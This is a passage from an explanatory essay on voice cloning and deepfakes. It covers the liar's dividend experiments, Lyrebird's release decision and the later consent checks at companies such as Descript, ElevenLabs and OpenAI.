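In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Schiff and colleagues tested whether liars can take advantage of doubt about real recordings. Participants learned of a real scandal in which a politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read a statement, invented for the study, in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation.

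The false denial worked on people who had read about the scandal. In the first experiment, it cut the share who opposed the politician from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. It mostly failed on people who had watched the scandal on video. This suggests that recordings are harder to deny than written reports, but none of the experiments used audio alone, and a voice recording may be easier to disown than a video.

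The one exception came in November 2022, when politicians who blamed their opponents for the supposed fake gained some support even against video evidence. The same denial had failed in February 2021. Between the two experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of software for faking video fell from 22% to 8%, which fits Chesney and Citron's prediction that the liar's dividend grows as the public learns that video can be faked. But the later experiment also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling runs high. And the other type of denial, which stressed how hard it is to know what is true, still failed against video.

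Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a clearer effect. They showed 182 people in Germany a genuine video of one of two American politicians slurring their words in a speech, followed by either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership more than a point higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology, and were more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video. This conflicts less with the American results than it seems to, because Schiff and colleagues compared denials of video with silence, whereas an apology confirms the accusation and probably lowers a politician's rating by itself. The German participants were also unlikely to have seen the videos before.

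Neither team found that a false denial reduced people's general trust in the media. The measured harm is that some politicians can escape some of the blame for things they did, which is narrower than a collapse of belief in all evidence.

### Teaching people what to do

Ternovski and colleagues cautioned that their result applied to alarming general warnings and that other kinds of information might work better. Some evidence supports this. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that brief tips about specific visual flaws helped people detect fake images without making them distrust real ones. In The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher described a study in which both written information and interactive games made people better at spotting fake video and audio of politicians.

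Tips of this kind may not last for voices, though. In 2017 Baumann could have told listeners to notice the buzzing and the missing breaths. Several years later, listeners in Barrington's study often mentioned breathing and background noise when explaining their judgments. Background noise did not help them, and Barrington and colleagues advised people to ignore it. They suggested asking the caller open-ended questions instead, because longer and unscripted speech seemed easier to judge. They based this advice on provisional results, and software that can hold a conversation makes it less reliable.

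A better answer to Mulligan's question is to hang up and call the person back on a number you already have. This works however good the clone is, and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. Awareness still matters, because nobody would bother to call back without knowing that a familiar voice might be fake. None of these experiments let listeners call back, so their results may understate how much awareness can protect people against telephone fraud. Calling back is much less use to a voter who hears a leaked recording of a politician, because the politician may lie about whether it is real.

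## Was release justified because others would do it, and what limits did Lyrebird add?

The founders also argued that if Lyrebird did not publish the technology, others would. De Brébisson told Lomas that those others might have bad intentions and might hide it from part of the population. He also said it made no sense to hold the technology back over possible misuse, because its benefits outweighed its harms and "a hammer can be used to build but also to break". Neither argument depended on people learning to doubt recordings.

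Lomas called this a fair point. Steve Weber, a professor at UC Berkeley's School of Information, independently made the same prediction to KQED. He said that if Lyrebird did not perfect the software, someone else soon would, and he was confident that governments and non-commercial groups were already working on it.

Lyrebird was right that others would build voice-cloning technology. Scientific American noted the week after the launch that Google's DeepMind had already revealed WaveNet, a system that generated humanlike speech. Facebook's researchers published a way of fitting new voices in July 2017, and Baidu's team published theirs in February 2018.

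### What the inevitability argument leaves open

Weber was predicting who would build the software. KQED did not quote him on the separate question of whether Lyrebird should give it to everyone. If a rival would have released an equally good tool a year later, Lyrebird's release would have added a year of misuse and a year of benefits. It would have added no harm only if the rival would have released its tool at the same time, with equally few safeguards.

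A year might also have helped people prepare defences. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, used voice cloning as their main example of how research can lead to harm. They pointed out that a US caller could easily fake a relative's phone number, which makes a cloned voice more useful to a fraudster. Phone companies could make faking numbers harder if they had time and a reason to do it. Ovadya and Whittlestone did not argue for any one release policy, and they took seriously the problem of "defectors" who ignore an agreement to hold back. They still thought that careful release could substantially reduce harm if it slowed the spread of tools for misuse.

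An invention also does not always turn quickly into something anyone can use. Their example was Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in a video in real time. Its developers did not share their code, and three years later nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product. This matters because the rivals de Brébisson had in mind could presumably write their own software, while a petty fraudster could not and so gains the most from a website that does all the work.

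De Brébisson's point about secrecy is harder to dismiss. If some government already had voice cloning, as Weber suspected, people were better off knowing that it was possible. But they could already learn that from the founders' clips before anyone could use the product. De Brébisson also told Lomas that anyone with an internet connection would be able to use the API, and that Lyrebird was not selling the technology to one company or government. Open access is a reasonable answer to the worry, which Ovadya and Whittlestone shared, that restricting research concentrates power in a few hands. Lyrebird could offer it and still check whose voice each customer wanted to copy.

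The hammer comparison is weakest on this point. A toolmaker has no control over a hammer after selling it. Lyrebird planned to offer its software over the internet and charge developers per generated sentence, so it could have asked for proof of permission before creating each voice and closed abusers' accounts.

### What people could actually use

Lyrebird released a narrower product than its founders had announced. In April 2017, Product Hunt listed it as "An API to copy anyone's voice". It listed the September beta as "Create your own digital voice using AI", and Hodgins introduced the beta in the post *Lyrebird Beta* as a way to record and save your own voice. One early user wrote that the clone "barely sounds like me apart from one or two words", while another found it pretty accurate after 100 sentences.

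The Next Web's *I trained an AI to copy my voice and it scared me silly* (22 January 2018) is the fullest public test of the limits. The writer had to read aloud 30 sentences shown on screen, about a minute of audio in all, and concluded that nobody could simply upload a minute of Kim Jong-un's speech and get a clone. The sentences were odd; ETF Trends quoted "Thousands of letters danced across the amateur author's screen."

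This worked as a consent check because almost nobody has already been recorded saying such things, so existing recordings were useless. To copy someone else's voice, a fraudster would have had to persuade that person to read out the whole list. The check did not establish the speaker's name or require explicit agreement.

Lyrebird may have had a technical reason for requiring users to read set sentences. Its software learned from recordings paired with transcripts, and a user who reads set sentences supplies both at once. The requirement is therefore not clear evidence that the company had become more cautious.

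Lyrebird had also changed the wording of its ethics statement. According to The Next Web, the company still said it was making the technology available to anyone, but now it was "introducing it incrementally so that society can adapt to it". This is in tension with the inevitability argument, because if society needs time to adapt, how fast each company releases its tools matters even when others are sure to follow.

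Lyrebird also offered to check whether any audio people sent in was authentic. This might have helped a newspaper with a suspicious file, but someone on the phone to a supposed relative could not have used it in time. The founders had also mentioned a "voice print" to mark generated speech. Such a mark can identify only the output of companies that add it, so its absence would not prove a recording genuine.

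The biggest gap concerned other people's voices. Lyrebird said it could make a high-quality digital voice of anyone who had given the customer permission. The Next Web could not tell how the company would verify that permission, or whether the person would have to read the sentences aloud. If a customer could just send in a recording, the public app's protection would not apply to this service.

### Sotelo's later answers

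Sotelo kept defending the technology after the beta came out. In December 2017 he appeared on a podcast from the public radio programme The World, and the host had his own voice cloned for the episode. The outline lists Sotelo considering the consequences of his technology and then discussing his "mission" to educate people about it.

By the time of the Bloomberg film in June 2018, he was relying more on inevitability. "Unfortunately, technology, it's not possible to stop it," ETF Trends quoted him as saying. He added that people should be careful about voice cloning but not really afraid of it, and that he was enthusiastic. The inevitability argument settles little, because Lyrebird could still set limits on its own app, which required users to read 30 sentences.

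There is no public evidence that criticism led Lyrebird to add these limits. The complaints came in April and the restricted beta in September, so criticism could have been the cause. But the timing fits other explanations equally well, including the technical one and the founders' own worries about fraud, which they had published on the first day.

There is also no documented case of anyone misusing Lyrebird's own tool. When Ovadya and Whittlestone listed harms from synthetic media in 2019, they included financial crimes committed with synthetic voices, but they mentioned Lyrebird only as an example of a company with a safeguard. The lack of documented cases is fairly weak evidence that nobody misused the tool, because investigators seldom learn which software made a fake. It is also of little use in judging the April 2017 plan, because the public app never let people copy any voice they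 liked.

### From Lyrebird to Descript

Lyrebird merged in 2019 with Descript, a company whose software lets people edit a recording by editing its transcript. The combined company used voice cloning in Overdub, a feature that let podcasters correct a mistake by typing the right words. Descript (2019) told customers that they could use Overdub only on their own voices. To enforce this, it made users record randomly generated sentences, a method it credited to the Lyrebird team.

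Descript has since loosened the rule slightly. In 2019 Digital Trends quoted Descript's promise that individuals could only make a model "of their own voice". Its current ethics statement allows any voice whose owner has authorised the clone. This permits the service that worried The Next Web in 2018, but Descript verifies the owner's permission through spoken consent.

In the same statement, asked what prevents other companies from offering similar technology to people with bad intentions, Descript says it hopes they will adopt similar constraints, though hoping does little to enforce them. De Brébisson had instead treated the existence of rivals as a reason to release. Descript is also less confident about detecting deepfakes than Lyrebird was when it offered to check people's audio, and says it is "unclear" what can be done.

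### Consent checks since then

ElevenLabs came closer to carrying out Lyrebird's original plan when it opened its voice-cloning beta in late January 2023 with few restrictions. Within days, people were using it to make celebrities appear to say hateful things. The company then limited cloning to paying customers and added a verification step. Its clones were much more convincing than Lyrebird's in 2017, so Lyrebird might not have attracted the same abuse. Still, the episode suggests that a company should have checks in place before releasing a voice-cloning tool.

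OpenAI tried to raise public awareness without offering general access to its Voice Engine model, whereas Lyrebird's founders had presented awareness as a result of general access. OpenAI developed the model in late 2022 and showed it to senior policymakers from the summer of 2023, according to its *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). A small group of partners began testing it privately in late 2023, according to *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024). The partners had to get explicit consent from each speaker and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. OpenAI said people needed to understand where the technology was heading "whether we ultimately deploy it widely ourselves or not".

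OpenAI was still testing Voice Engine privately when people received a fake call in Biden's cloned voice. Pindrop traced the call to ElevenLabs' technology. De Brébisson was right to the extent that one company's caution cannot prevent misuse of another company's tool.

By 2025 many companies still had very weak checks. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six products it examined lacked basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami gave the details:

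| Product | Check in the 2025 test | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | User ticks a box saying the speaker has agreed | Anyone can tick it falsely |
| Resemble AI | User records audio in real time | Testers played a recording from a computer |
| Descript | User records a specific consent statement | Somewhat effective, though another cloning tool could fake the statement |

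ElevenLabs replied that it had other safeguards. Biometric Update reported that these included customer screening, a spoken test called a voice captcha, and a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures. Even if the block works, it doesn't protect private people, whose cloned voices could be used in fake calls to their families.

The captcha and the tick-box may apply to different grades of clone. *Alania-2* (2026), a technical report on a Turkish speech system, describes such a split. Customers who want a professional clone must do a live reading, and the company compares their voice with the one in the recordings. For an instant clone, customers only have to state that the speaker has consented, which the developers acknowledge is the only safeguard against misuse.

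Several companies now ask speakers to state their consent aloud. Microsoft requires a recording in which speakers give their names and the name of the company that will use their voice. As of 2026, OpenAI lets only eligible customers clone a voice from a recording. It requires an exact consent phrase and rejects a voice sample from a different speaker. A fixed phrase makes the agreement explicit, which Lyrebird's odd sentences did not, but it also lets a fraudster know in advance which words to forge.

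Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) combines the two ideas. In this demonstration from a company that hosts AI models, a language model writes a new consent sentence for each user, along with a second sentence on an everyday topic. The cloning software starts only after the speaker has said them. Hugging Face recommends accepting audio only from a live microphone, and concedes that someone could still produce the sentences with another cloning tool. (A person who can already do that has less need of the protected tool, except perhaps to get a better copy.)

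The unprotected tools therefore matter most, and some are easy to find. xAI's guide *Custom Voices*, updated in October 2026, tells customers to upload a clip of up to two minutes and start using the voice immediately. It does not mention a consent recording, although the company may check permission another way. Researchers who publish cloning models often leave consent checks to whoever uses them. *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) urges practitioners to consider verifying speakers' consent before using the model in a product.

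Consumer groups have asked for enforcement as well as better design. Consumer Reports argued that companies with minimal safeguards might already be breaking consumer protection law. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked federal and state regulators to investigate Speechify, one of the four companies that had relied on a tick-box, for failing to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm.
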